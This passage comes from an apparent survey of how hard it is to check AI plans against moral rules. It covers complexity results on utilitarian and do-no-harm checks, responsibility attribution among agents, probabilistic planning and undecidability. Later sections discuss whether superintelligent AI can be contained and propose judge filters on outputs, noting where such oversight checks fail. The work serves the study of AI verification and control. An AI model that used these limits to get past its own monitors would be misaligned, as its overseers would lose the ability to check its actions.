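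Utilitarians also have a more direct reply, which R. Eugene Bales gave in 1971 and Peter Railton developed in 1984. They distinguish a standard of rightness, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, a method for choosing what to do. *Doing Wrong with Others* (Baum 2025) states the standard for a family of theories called maximizing objective act-consequentialism: an act is right if and only if no alternative has better consequences. This standard doesn't mention calculation, so an act can meet it even if the agent chose it out of habit. An agent who tried to calculate the consequences of everything might do worse than one who followed good rules of thumb.

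The example of a locked safe shows why the reply is persuasive. If a safe contains medicine that would save someone's life, the best thing to do is dial the right code, even if nobody knows it, and anyone is physically able to dial it. Similarly, a best plan can exist that nobody is able to identify, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

The reply works as a defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone who has to verify a plan. A verifier has to determine whether the plan meets the standard, not choose what to do, and determining that is PSPACE-complete. The comparison with the safe fails here because the door opens when someone dials the right code, but nothing comparable happens when an agent finds the best plan. Someone who approves a plan because the agent used a sensible decision procedure has verified only that the agent followed the procedure, not that the plan is right in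 the utilitarian sense.

A consistent utilitarian could answer that verification has consequences too. Searching for a better plan takes time, and the patient has no blanket while the search continues. At some point it is best to stop searching and approve the plan. This is sensible advice, but it changes the meaning of the approval from "no better plan exists" to "further searching wasn't worthwhile". When the stakes are high and a better plan is hard to find, the approved plan can be much worse than the best one.

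*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) builds this kind of limitation into its account of ethics. It treats ethical theories as efficient ways for limited agents to handle different kinds of problem, rather than as rival accounts of moral truth. Its ideal agent represents every morally relevant being and adds up welfare over the whole future, with later welfare counting for less. Real agents save effort by limiting depth, the number of steps they look ahead, and breadth, the number of beings and interactions they represent. A model of a ward with thirty patients who can all affect one another has a breadth of 900, counting the 30 patients and the 870 directed influences between them. An agent can reduce this by treating the whole ward as one unit, but it must then treat all thirty patients alike at every step.

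On this account, one should judge a method by its regret, the expected loss from using it instead of the ideal, and compare it with other methods that have the same resources. Measuring regret is more useful to a verifier than asking whether a plan is the best possible, because it distinguishes a plan that falls short by 1 from one that falls short by 1,000. But a plan's exact regret depends on the value of the best alternative, so computing it runs into the same difficulty. Researchers can measure regret exactly in situations small enough to search completely, and then have to hope that a method that did well there also does well in larger ones.

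Kanwal and colleagues also point out that agents with the same values can disagree because they divide their limited resources differently. Verifiers can disagree for the same reason. Even with the same planning task and utility function, one verifier could approve a plan that another rejects after searching longer and finding a better one.

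## What changes when other agents and the environment can respond?

In the planning tasks considered so far, a plan determines everything that happens, because only the agent acts and events outside its control occur at set times. If other people or programs can act too, the same plan can lead to many sequences of events, and a checker has to consider what the others might do. Comparing two given plans then becomes as hard as planning itself. If the agent and its environment can also respond to each other, some checks are 2EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them.

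### Best cases and worst cases

The number of possible histories grows quickly when other agents can act, as in the example of the childcare robot that shares toys between Adam and Beth. In the full model, which Grandi and colleagues published in 2023, the children are agents too. At each step, the robot and each child can do nothing or try to move one of four toys from one of the three to another, so each has 25 options. A move fails if somebody else tries to move the same toy at the same time. The two children together have 25 × 25 = 625 combinations of options at each step, so a two-step plan for the robot can lead to 625 × 625 = 390,625 histories.

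A joint plan fixes the actions of all three agents. It produces a single history, so comparing two joint plans under ranked values is still in P. This is useful if a central planner controls everyone. For a robot that controls only itself, Grandi and colleagues define two comparisons:

- the best-case comparison prefers the plan whose best possible history is better;
- the worst-case comparison prefers the plan whose worst possible history is better.

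Both problems are PSPACE-complete, and the earlier example of the locked medicine cabinet shows why. Suppose a robot can sign a release form or not, and a nurse can give the patient the medicine only if the form is signed and she opens the cabinet. If the only value is that the patient gets the medicine, signing has a better best case than not signing exactly when some sequence of actions opens the cabinet. Deciding whether such a sequence exists is again a planning problem. If we replace the nurse with a thief, the same difficulty arises for the worst case.

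A worst-case comparison may also fail to distinguish any of the plans. Suppose the robot has the only two toys. If it hands one to Adam, he may grab the toy at the same moment, and the two moves block each other. If it keeps the toys, both children may grab the same one and block each other. Whatever the robot does, in the worst case neither child gets a toy and somebody tries to take one that isn't theirs. The comparison therefore rates all the robot's plans as equal, even those in which it tries to snatch toys from the children.

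The best-case comparison works here because a robot that snatches toys violates a value even if the children behave perfectly. But it fails when, for example, any of several agents could empty a bin. If one agent does nothing, the best case is that another empties it, so the comparison shows no difference between emptying the bin and doing nothing.

### Making an outcome happen and letting it happen

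Grandi and colleagues propose comparing plans by responsibility instead. An agent is actively responsible for an outcome if the outcome was avoidable and the agent's plan forces it whatever the others do. An agent is passively responsible if the outcome occurs and the agent could have prevented it by acting differently while everyone else acted the same. An agent is to blame if it is responsible for violating a value, and it anticipates blame if its plan could lead to a history in which it is to blame.

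Judging a plan by the blame its agent can anticipate accounts for both omissions and violations by others. An agent that doesn't empty the bin anticipates passive blame, because others might not empty it either. A robot that tries to snatch a toy is to blame for violating the rule against taking toys, but a robot that never tries is not, even if the children break the rule. However, detecting anticipated blame is PSPACE-complete for both kinds of responsibility.

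As with the utilitarian test, the difficulty depends on how long the alternative plans may be. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) considers only alternatives with as many steps as the agent's own plan. Detecting anticipated passive responsibility is then NP-complete, because the other agents' actions and a different plan for the agent form a short witness. Grandi and colleagues set a separate limit on the length of alternatives, so an alternative can be exponentially longer than the agent's plan.

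Active and passive responsibility both miss some cases. Parker and colleagues describe three men who push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No man forced the outcome alone, and none could have prevented it, because the other two would still have pushed. This is the two-valve problem with several agents. To cover it, Parker and colleagues define contributive responsibility, which an agent has if some group's actions guaranteed the outcome but would not have done so without that agent's part. Any two of the men form such a group. Deciding whether an agent has contributive responsibility is in Σ₂ᴾ, since a checker has to find a suitable group and then rule out every way outsiders could have prevented the outcome.

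Contributive responsibility is easier to check before the event. Each man can foresee that perhaps only one of the others will push, in which case his own push would make the difference, so he anticipates passive responsibility too. Parker and colleagues found that an agent anticipates contributive responsibility exactly when it anticipates passive responsibility, so this check is also NP-complete.

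They also proved that agents who cannot communicate can coordinate by avoiding passive responsibility. If every agent chooses a plan that could never make it passively responsible for the failure of a shared goal, the group achieves the goal whenever that is possible. If all three men want to save the car, each avoids responsibility by not pushing, so the car stays where it is, although no man could have guaranteed this alone. But agents don't always have such plans. When two people meet in a narrow corridor, each can step left or right, and either choice can lead to a collision that the other choice would have avoided.

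### From plans to strategies

A person in a corridor can also follow a strategy instead of a fixed plan, by waiting to see which way the other person steps. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) extends active and passive responsibility to strategies. It treats everything outside the agent as one player, the environment, which follows its own strategy in responding to each of the agent's moves. One LTLf formula describes the outcome, and another limits how the environment may respond.

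In their example, a robot looking after a plant decides whether to water it in the morning and again in the evening, and it may also rain. If rain is possible but not certain, a robot that waters in the morning has active responsibility for the plant getting water at least once. If rain is certain, the robot doesn't have this responsibility, because the plant would have got water anyway. A robot that never waters has passive responsibility if the plant stays dry.

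Suppose instead that the plant needs water exactly once. The table shows how often it gets water, counting rain and the robot's watering separately.

| Robot's strategy | No rain | Rain in the morning | Rain in the evening | Rain both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Water in the morning | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Water both times | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Water in the evening if the morning was dry | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

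Every strategy fails in some weather where another would have succeeded. The robot therefore anticipates passive responsibility whichever strategy it chooses, and a checker that rejected strategies for this reason would reject them all.

De Giacomo and colleagues therefore add a stricter notion, strong passive responsibility, which they call "inexcusable" in an earlier version, *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024). An agent has it if another strategy would have avoided the bad outcome this time and also avoids it whenever the agent's own strategy does. Watering both times is inexcusable because it never succeeds. A strategy is best-effort if it cannot lead to inexcusable responsibility, and at least one such strategy always exists. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) extends this idea to several agents working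 on one business process.

De Giacomo and colleagues classify watering in the morning as best-effort, although according to the table it should be inexcusable too. It succeeds only if there is no rain, while watering in the evening only after a dry morning also succeeds if it rains just in the morning. They classify it as best-effort because their definition allows the weather to depend on what the robot does. For example, it might stay dry all day if the robot waters in the morning, but rain both times if it doesn't. In that case, only watering in the morning would succeed.

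Such dependence is realistic if the environment consists of people, but not if it is the weather. If a dry day and a wet day are both possible whatever the robot does, no LTLf description can rule out weather that depends on the robot, because each history is possible by itself and the dependence shows only when histories are compared. The definition can therefore excuse an agent because of a situation that could never arise.

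### Why it is harder to check for an excuse

De Giacomo and colleagues measure how hard these checks are separately for each input. All the checks take polynomial time in the size of the strategy and are 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the environment description. The checks for active and ordinary passive responsibility are PSPACE-complete in the size of the outcome formula, but the check for inexcusable responsibility is 2EXPTIME-complete.

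The results for passive responsibility also hold after the event, when the checker receives the history as well. Checking time grows only polynomially with its length. But even a complete history records only how the environment responded to what the agent did, so the checker still has to consider how the environment might have responded to other actions.

The environment description makes verification harder because it can have hidden consequences. Suppose it requires that the robot not water in the evening if it rained in the morning. The environment cannot control the robot, so it can guarantee this only if it never rains in the morning. A checker has to work out all such consequences to know which histories are possible, which amounts to solving a game between the environment and the agent.

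To detect ordinary passive responsibility, the checker searches for two histories. In the first, the agent follows its strategy and the outcome occurs. In the second, the agent departs from its strategy at some point and avoids the outcome, while the environment responds as it did in the first for as long as the agent's moves are the same. These histories may be exponentially long, but for a fixed environment description a program can build them step by step, storing only what each still has to satisfy, so it needs only polynomial memory. The check is also PSPACE-hard, because an agent is responsible only for avoidable outcomes, and deciding whether any history avoids a given LTLf outcome is already PSPACE-complete.

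Two histories cannot show that the agent had no excuse. For every point the strategy can reach, the checker has to know whether the agent could still guarantee success, could succeed only if the environment responded favourably, or could no longer succeed. A best-effort strategy must guarantee success wherever it can, and otherwise keep success possible wherever it can. To find out what the agent could guarantee, the checker has to solve another game, in which the agent needs a reply to every possible response. De Giacomo and colleagues' algorithm builds a graph of all the situations in this game, and the size of that graph can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

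An example with a coin shows why no fast shortcut exists. Suppose a robot has a difficult task in an office where people move about as they please. It can attempt the task, or it can toss a coin at the start and stop, in which case heads counts as success and tails as failure. If some strategy guarantees success at the task, tossing the coin is inexcusable. If none does, tossing the coin is best-effort, because every attempt at the task could fail in a case where the coin would have landed heads. A checker that could judge the coin toss could therefore also determine whether any strategy guarantees success, which is a 2EXPTIME-complete problem. (The proof in the 2024 version has a gap here. It lets the robot attempt the task after the coin lands tails, so stopping could be inexcusable even if no strategy guarantees success. Making the toss final, as in this example, repairs the proof.)

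Finding a strategy that avoids inexcusable responsibility is also 2EXPTIME-complete. Checking a given strategy is in the same complexity class as finding a good one, whereas a Sudoku solution is easier to check than to find.

How much this matters in practice depends on which input is large. Many moral rules, such as "never enter an occupied room", are short, so even doubly exponential growth may be manageable. A description of everything other agents might do is likely to be much longer, so the computation needed to handle it is the more serious problem.

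### How the strategy is written down

The checks are polynomial in the size of the strategy only if somebody has written the strategy out as a finite-state machine, which is a list of states, each with an action and the next state for every possible observation. The size of the strategy is the number of states. For example, watering in the evening if the morning was dry takes four states: waiting in the morning, watering in the evening, not watering in the evening, and stopping.

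Other strategies need far more states. If a robot inspects twenty doors and its later actions depend on exactly which ones were open, a state machine for its strategy needs over a million states to record what it found. A program for the same strategy may be only a page long, because it can store the twenty results in twenty bits of memory. A check that takes polynomial time in the size of the state machine can therefore take exponential time in the length of the program.

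Some questions about responsibility can be answered efficiently when a model lists all its states. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) gives a polynomial-time method for finding which states of a system are responsible when it fails to keep returning to a desired condition. For a more general class of goals, no polynomial-time method is known.

### Degrees of responsibility

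The definitions so far treat remote and likely possibilities alike. *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) uses probabilities to define degrees of active and passive responsibility. In its example, two agents can each try to catch a ball or hold back, and they collide if both try. Suppose each tries with probability ½ and they collide. There were three equally likely ways to avoid the collision, and the first agent holds back while the second tries in only one of them. The first agent's degree of passive responsibility is therefore ⅓.

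Mu and colleagues proved that a program can use polynomial memory to check statements about these degrees of responsibility, and to find joint plans from which no agent would gain by deviating alone when each weighs its reward against its responsibility. This puts both problems in PSPACE, but it doesn't mean that adding probabilities makes the earlier checks easier, because the model is restricted. It lists every state, and outcomes have to occur within a fixed number of steps. An agent's choice may depend only on the current state, so a robot can keep a promise only if the modeller includes the promise in the state.

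*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides responsibility among several agents. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have failed to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The crash probability would therefore have been 0.6 if only the second car had braked, 0.2 if only the first had, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both had.

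Mu and Najib use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. It averages the difference that each car's failure to brake makes when the other car brakes and when it doesn't:

- first car: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64;
- second car: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

The first car has more responsibility because it was more likely to stop if it braked. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is a risk that the cars could not have avoided. Calculating an agent's share requires going through every group of the other agents, and with thirty agents there are 536,870,912 such groups for each one. Checking statements about these shares is still in PSPACE, because a program can go through the groups one at a time.

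### Causing an outcome without being able to prevent it

An agent can cause an outcome that it could not have prevented, or fail to prevent one that it didn't cause. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) defines causal and strategic responsibility separately. In its example, two killers each put half a lethal dose of poison in a drink, and a waiter serves it to the victim. The waiter helped cause the death but could not have prevented it by refusing, because the second killer would then have served the drink. A guard could have stepped in but did nothing.

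| | Caused the attempted murder | Could have prevented it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no | no |
| The guard | no | yes | no |

On this account, the guard is not a cause because doing nothing never causes anything. A checker that checked only what an agent could have prevented would miss the waiter, as well as the drone that bombed refugees whom the rebels would otherwise have killed. A checker that checked only for causes would miss the guard.

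Karimian and colleagues do not analyse how hard their definitions are to check. Their language allows an agent infinitely many possible moves, so the complexity results for finite models don't automatically apply to it.

Requiring both conditions clears the waiter, but only because the second killer was ready to serve the drink. Without that backup, the waiter could have prevented the attempt by not serving the drink, and so would have met both conditions, as the killers do, despite not knowing about the poison. Karimian and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller account must include what agents know and intend.

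## What if outcomes are uncertain, or the agent is an arbitrary program?

The planning tasks that Lindner and colleagues use specify the exact initial state and the exact effect of every action. Real agents seldom know this much. They may not know the initial state, their actions may sometimes fail, and they may see only part of what happens. This makes verification harder, but an algorithm can still check any particular plan. If the checker has to judge arbitrary computer programs instead, no algorithm gives the right answer every time.

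### An unknown initial state

Suppose a cleaning robot doesn't know which of twenty buckets contain bleach. There are then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible initial states, and we must decide whether the robot's plan avoids every harmful fact whichever one it starts in. This problem is co-NP-complete, whereas one simulation would be enough if the initial state were known.

It is in co-NP because one bad initial state is a short proof that the plan is unsafe, which a checker can verify by simulating the plan from that state. A small change to the earlier proof about the safety barrier shows that the problem is also hard. In that proof, the choice of which actions to skip determined which of the formula's variables were true. Here, the variables v₁, …, vₙ have unknown initial values. The plan consists of the actions C₁, …, Cₘ, which record whether each clause is true, followed by an action that floods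 a cellar if all the clauses are. The cellar floods from some initial state exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so the plan is safe from every initial state exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Many cases are much easier than this. If the plan pours ammonia only into bucket 3, the other nineteen buckets don't matter, which leaves two cases to check.

An unknown initial state doesn't raise the complexity class of the harder checks. For the do-no-harm principle, the witness must now include an initial state as well as a list of actions to skip, but the check is still co-NP-complete. A utilitarian checker can go through the initial states one at a time, reusing the same memory, so its problem is still PSPACE-complete. But requiring a plan to be the best from every initial state is often too strict. If a patient's medicine is in one of two cupboards and a robot has time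 to open only one, either choice is wrong in one of the two cases. To choose between them, the robot needs to know how likely each case is.

### Actions that may fail

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) studies actions that have several possible results with known probabilities. The problem is to decide whether a given plan reaches its goal with a probability above some threshold. For a moral constraint, the goal could be that nobody gets hurt.

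Their example is building a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building then produces a castle with probability ½ if there is a moat and ¼ if there isn't. A plan that digs twice and then builds has a moat with probability ¾, so it succeeds with probability ¾ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 0.4375. A strategy that stops digging as soon as there is a moat, and digs at most three times, succeeds with probability 0.46875 and digs only 1.75 times on average.

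This model has only four states. For a domain described by many variables, evaluating a plan is PP-complete. PP (probabilistic polynomial time) is the class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of a set of cases pass a test, where a computer can test each case quickly but there may be exponentially many cases. The standard example is deciding whether a logical formula is true for more than half of the ways to assign true or false to its variables. PP contains both NP and co-NP and lies inside PSPACE.

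To prove hardness, Littman and colleagues turn a formula into a plan with a single action, which tosses a coin for each variable and then evaluates the formula. The plan's probability of success is the share of assignments that make the formula true. The earlier formula, which is true whenever its three variables are not all the same, holds for six of the eight assignments, so its plan succeeds with probability 0.75. Any one of those six is enough to show that the formula can be true, but not that most assignments make it true.

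Checking that a plan carries no risk of harm is co-NP-complete, because one possible course of events that ends in harm is enough to show that the plan breaks the rule. Checking that the risk stays below 1% is PP-complete. The 1% limit is more reasonable, since almost everything carries some risk, but it is harder to verify. Simulating the plan many times gives an estimate of the risk, but may not settle whether it is just above or just below the limit. Expected utility is no easier to check, because a plan's expected total is the sum of each fact's value times its probability.

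Finding a plan is harder still. Deciding whether any plan with at most a given number of steps exceeds the threshold is NP^PP-complete. NP^PP is the class of problems that a program could solve by guessing a short answer and checking it with an imaginary device that solves PP problems.

If a strategy may contain loops, verifying it is as hard as finding one. Littman and colleagues proved that both problems are then PSPACE-complete, even if every action's outcome is certain. A short loop can run for a very long time. For the row of switches that works like a binary counter, the one-line loop "turn on the rightmost switch that is off" runs for over a million steps when there are twenty switches.

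### Hidden information

The standard model for decisions under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, in which each action brings a reward and leads to possible next states with known probabilities. If the agent always sees the current state, known methods find the best strategy in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that this problem is among the hardest in P. It also proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the agent sees only part of the state and acts for a limited number of steps.

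An agent that sees the whole state can choose its best action from the state and the current time alone, but an agent that sees less may need everything it has observed so far. As with the robot that inspects twenty doors, the number of possible histories doubles with every yes/no observation, and each history could require a different action. A program can still search the tree of actions and observations one branch at a time, so polynomial memory is enough.

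Verifying a compactly written strategy is easier. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000), evaluating one over a limited number of steps is PP-complete, even if the agent can't see the whole state, and finding the best one is NP^PP-complete.

Without a limit on the number of steps, finding a plan can become impossible in general. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always decide whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. Their result requires that plans may be arbitrarily long and that the agent has only probabilistic information about the state.

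In ordinary planning, a search can eventually stop because there are finitely many states and the shortest plan never visits one twice. Here, each action changes the probabilities of the states, and those probabilities can take infinitely many values, so the search may never return to a situation it has already covered.

| | Verifying a given plan or strategy | Finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, plan of limited length | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
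| Chance, strategy of limited size with loops | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Hidden information, limited steps, compact strategy | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Hidden information, limited steps, any strategy | the strategy may be too long to write down | PSPACE-complete |
| Hidden information, unlimited steps | PSPACE-complete for a compact strategy with loops | undecidable |

A utilitarian check is also undecidable in the last case, even for a plan with one action. In the earlier coin-toss example, the agent can toss a coin at the start and stop, with heads counting as success. Tossing the coin is the best available plan exactly when no other plan succeeds with a probability above ½, so a program that could always verify this would solve the undecidable problem.

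*Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* (Rintanen, 2012) avoids this difficulty by leaving out probabilities. The question becomes whether an agent can keep acting forever without leaving the desired states. The agent then only has to track which states are possible, and since there are finitely many sets of states, an algorithm can search them all.

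### Regret as a moral test

Most programs that make moral decisions under uncertainty maximize expected utility. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) object that this reduces every outcome to one number. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which many people would reject.

They use philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection, which judges a decision from the viewpoint of each possible outcome, given what the agent could have known. For example, suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. The company has no reason to regret choosing the drug even if the research fails, because the risk was worth taking. If it makes the beauty product instead, it has reason to regret missing the chance to save lives.

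Kolker and colleagues compare strategies in this way under several moral theories at once. An outcome of one strategy counts as regrettable under a theory if

- some outcome of another strategy is better according to that theory, and
- the other strategy could also be expected to do better in advance.

A strategy's non-acceptability is its probability of ending in a regrettable outcome, summed over the theories. The program chooses the strategy with the lowest non-acceptability. Some theories can also have priority over others, in which case an objection based on a lower-ranked theory doesn't count against a strategy that is better under a higher-ranked one.

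The main example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simple version, a new supply arrives in two hours, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits, so he dies with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. If he steals the insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. With each death counted as −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting −8.4. If these are the only options, waiting scores 0.84 under a utilitarian theory, because Hal's death is regrettable whenever it happens, and stealing scores 0. If we add an equally ranked theory that forbids stealing, stealing scores 1, because it violates that theory whatever happens, and waiting narrowly wins with the lower score.

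The planning algorithm first searches for undominated strategies, meaning those for which no alternative is better in one respect and at least as good in all others. It then compares these strategies by their regrettable outcomes. A budget can also limit how much the agent spends on moral aims before it reaches its ordinary goal. Without a budget, a program that manages investments might give to charity until the business went bankrupt.

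Kolker and colleagues tested the algorithm on a longer version of the insulin problem, with ten-minute steps, separate theories for Hal's and Carla's welfare, and a chance that Hal gets caught.

| Theories | Chosen strategy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla count equally | steal | 0.109 |
| Hal has priority | steal | 0 |
| Carla has priority | wait | 0 |
| Hal and Carla count equally, stealing is wrong | steal | 0.237 |
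| Hal has priority, stealing is wrong without compensation | steal and leave money | 0.147 |

The runs took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a laptop, but the model had only 286 combinations of state and time, and the search had to expand at least 243 of them. A strategy can have exponentially many possible histories, and the second stage compares them all. Kolker and colleagues therefore expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and recommend the algorithm for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny. In the tests, the method responded sensibly to changes in the theories, but the tests cover a single dilemma, and people chose its probabilities and values.

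### Can a checker judge any program?

A strategy with loops already resembles a computer program, but general programs can also use unlimited memory. This makes it undecidable whether a given program eventually stops on a given input, which means that no program can answer this question correctly in every case. This question is called the halting problem. Suppose a program A could always answer it. We could then write a program A′ that takes any program B and uses A to check whether B stops when given its own code as input. A′ then runs forever if B would stop, and stops if B wouldn't. If A′ receives its own code, it stops exactly when it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so A can't exist.

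Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem covers "never causes harm" but not "is less than a page long", which concerns only how a program is written.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Given any program T and input I, they construct a program that runs T on I, without affecting the outside world, and then harms people. This program does harm exactly when T stops on I. An algorithm that could recognize harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

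For example, suppose a program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and floods a cellar if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true. A checker that runs the program will eventually discover any harm, but running it can never confirm that it is safe.

Accepting only programs that always stop does not avoid the problem, as Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) show in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In their version of the trolley problem, an engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch. A robot has to detain her if the software could ever send a train towards workers on the track, and release her otherwise. The robot has the full source code, nothing is random, and one of the two choices is clearly right.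 The engineer also promises that the software is fast, taking at most c·n + c steps on an input of length n, for some fixed c.

The robot's problem is still undecidable. The engineer could write software that uses only the length n of its input, simulates some program B for n steps, and misdirects the train if B stops within that time. Every run is short, but a dangerous input exists if and only if B eventually stops. The checker would have to consider infinitely many input lengths.

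### What the theorems leave open

These proofs are correct, but they apply to checkers that have to handle every program. *CSER's Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers likewise predict what particular programs will do, and can write programs that are easier to predict.

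Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as input, and conclude that methods for restricted kinds of program won't help. CSER answers that designers could build a very capable AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Agents that write and execute their own code are closer to the machine Alfonseca and colleagues describe, but their operators can still restrict what that code does and how long it runs.

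The argument's definition of containment is also very demanding. A control strategy must stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that the best achievable result is a small but positive error rate, but all the errors could be false alarms. A checker that accepts only programs proved safe never passes a harmful one, provided the proofs' assumptions are true, though it does reject some harmless programs.

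Some philosophical papers claim much more than the theorems support. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues from the halting problem that artificial agents cannot predict the results of their algorithms before running them. But a program can easily check that a loop counting to ten will stop, and Lindner and colleagues' checks always finish. The theorem also doesn't show that people can do any better. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) similarly argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. But a system that can run programs with undecidable behaviour won't necessarily run them.

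*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that are guaranteed to stop. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations such as additions and multiplications. If its input always has L bits, a checker can test all 2^L inputs, so any property of its output that a program can test is decidable. The fixed input size is essential, as the railway software shows. Even with a fixed size, testing every input can be impractical, since an input of only 100 bits has more than 10³⁰ possible values.

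The guarantee can disappear when an agent runs a language model in a loop, because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They want this number to be manageable, and mention 2⁸⁰ as preferable to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even 2⁸⁰ steps would take about 38 million years on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

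Real computers have limited memory, so in principle their behaviour is always decidable. Melo and colleagues reply that checking one computer would require a much larger one, which would itself need checking. But for a single run without further input, the checker needs only about twice as much memory. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so if it hasn't stopped after 2^M steps, it never will. The checker can simulate the machine and count its steps up to that limit. The real obstacle is time, since even one kilobyte of memory allows 2⁸¹⁹² states.

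Melo and colleagues propose a more practical solution, a filter in which a separate program called a judge tests each output of the system and substitutes a harmless default if the output fails. The judge needs to consider only that output, not every possible input, so the filter works for any system that always stops. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. For an agent that outputs plans, the judge would have to check each plan against a moral constraint. This check takes one pass over the plan if the constraint is a list of forbidden actions, but it is PSPACE-complete if the constraint is the utilitarian principle.

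## Which cheaper checks work, and what do they miss?

The full checks for harm and for the best outcome can take far too long, but a verifier can make them faster in two ways. It can accept only restricted kinds of planning task, for which a fast method always gives the right answer, or it can use a fast method on any task and tolerate some mistakes. Such a method may pass a bad plan or reject a good one. Most of the methods below make only one of these errors, so it matters which one a method makes.

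### When harm is easy to check

Checking the do-no-harm principle takes linear time if the planning task has no preconditions, conditional effects or exogenous events. We can derive this from the definitions that Lindner and colleagues give. In such a task, an action always sets the same variables to the same values. The final value of a variable therefore comes from the last action that set it, or from the initial state if no action did. A harm v = d at the end of a plan is avoidable exactly when

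- v had another value at the start, or
- some action in the plan sets v to another value.

If v starts with a value other than d, skipping every action avoids the harm. If some action sets v to another value, keeping only that action avoids it. Otherwise, v starts as d and every action that sets v sets it to d, so no subplan can avoid the harm.

For example, suppose a robot's plan for closing a workshop ends with three harmful facts.

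| Harmful fact at the end | Value at the start | Values the actions set | Avoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| floor wet | wet | dry, then wet | yes |
| window broken | intact | broken | yes |
| heating off | off | none | no |

One pass through the plan fills in this table, and the plan fails because of the floor and the window.

Action preconditions don't make the check harder. The checker can keep every action up to and including the one that sets the other value, rather than that action alone, and skip the rest. The kept actions run exactly as they did in the original plan, so their preconditions hold. The difficulty must therefore come from conditional effects or exogenous events. The proof about the safety barrier needs only conditional effects, and an exogenous event can replace a conditional effect because it changes something only if its precondition holds.

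Preconditions do matter under a more lenient rule, which counts a harm only if the agent could have skipped some actions, avoided the harm and still reached its goal. Suppose only one action in a plan breaks a window. The harm counts if the robot could have left out that action, perhaps along with others, and still succeeded. A fast method for checking this could be applied to each action in turn to find out whether the plan contains any superfluous actions. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) reports that finding out whether a plan contains superfluous actions is NP-complete even without conditional effects or events.

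### Limiting the length of the alternatives

The utilitarian test drops from PSPACE to co-NP if we compare the plan only with alternatives of polynomial length, say at most n² steps for a task of size n. Any better plan is then short enough to serve as a witness that the original fails the test.

The test is still co-NP-hard. We can show this with a task in which the agent chooses truth values for the variables of a formula, locks them, and then evaluates the clauses one at a time. The only fact with a value is "all clauses true", which is worth 1. Doing nothing is then optimal exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

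A polynomial limit on the number of steps doesn't make the test fast. If an agent has twenty actions, one of which is to do nothing, a limit of three steps leaves 8,000 sequences to try. A limit of ten steps leaves about ten trillion, which would take almost four months at a million simulations per second. The test is in P only if the limit stays fixed as the task grows.

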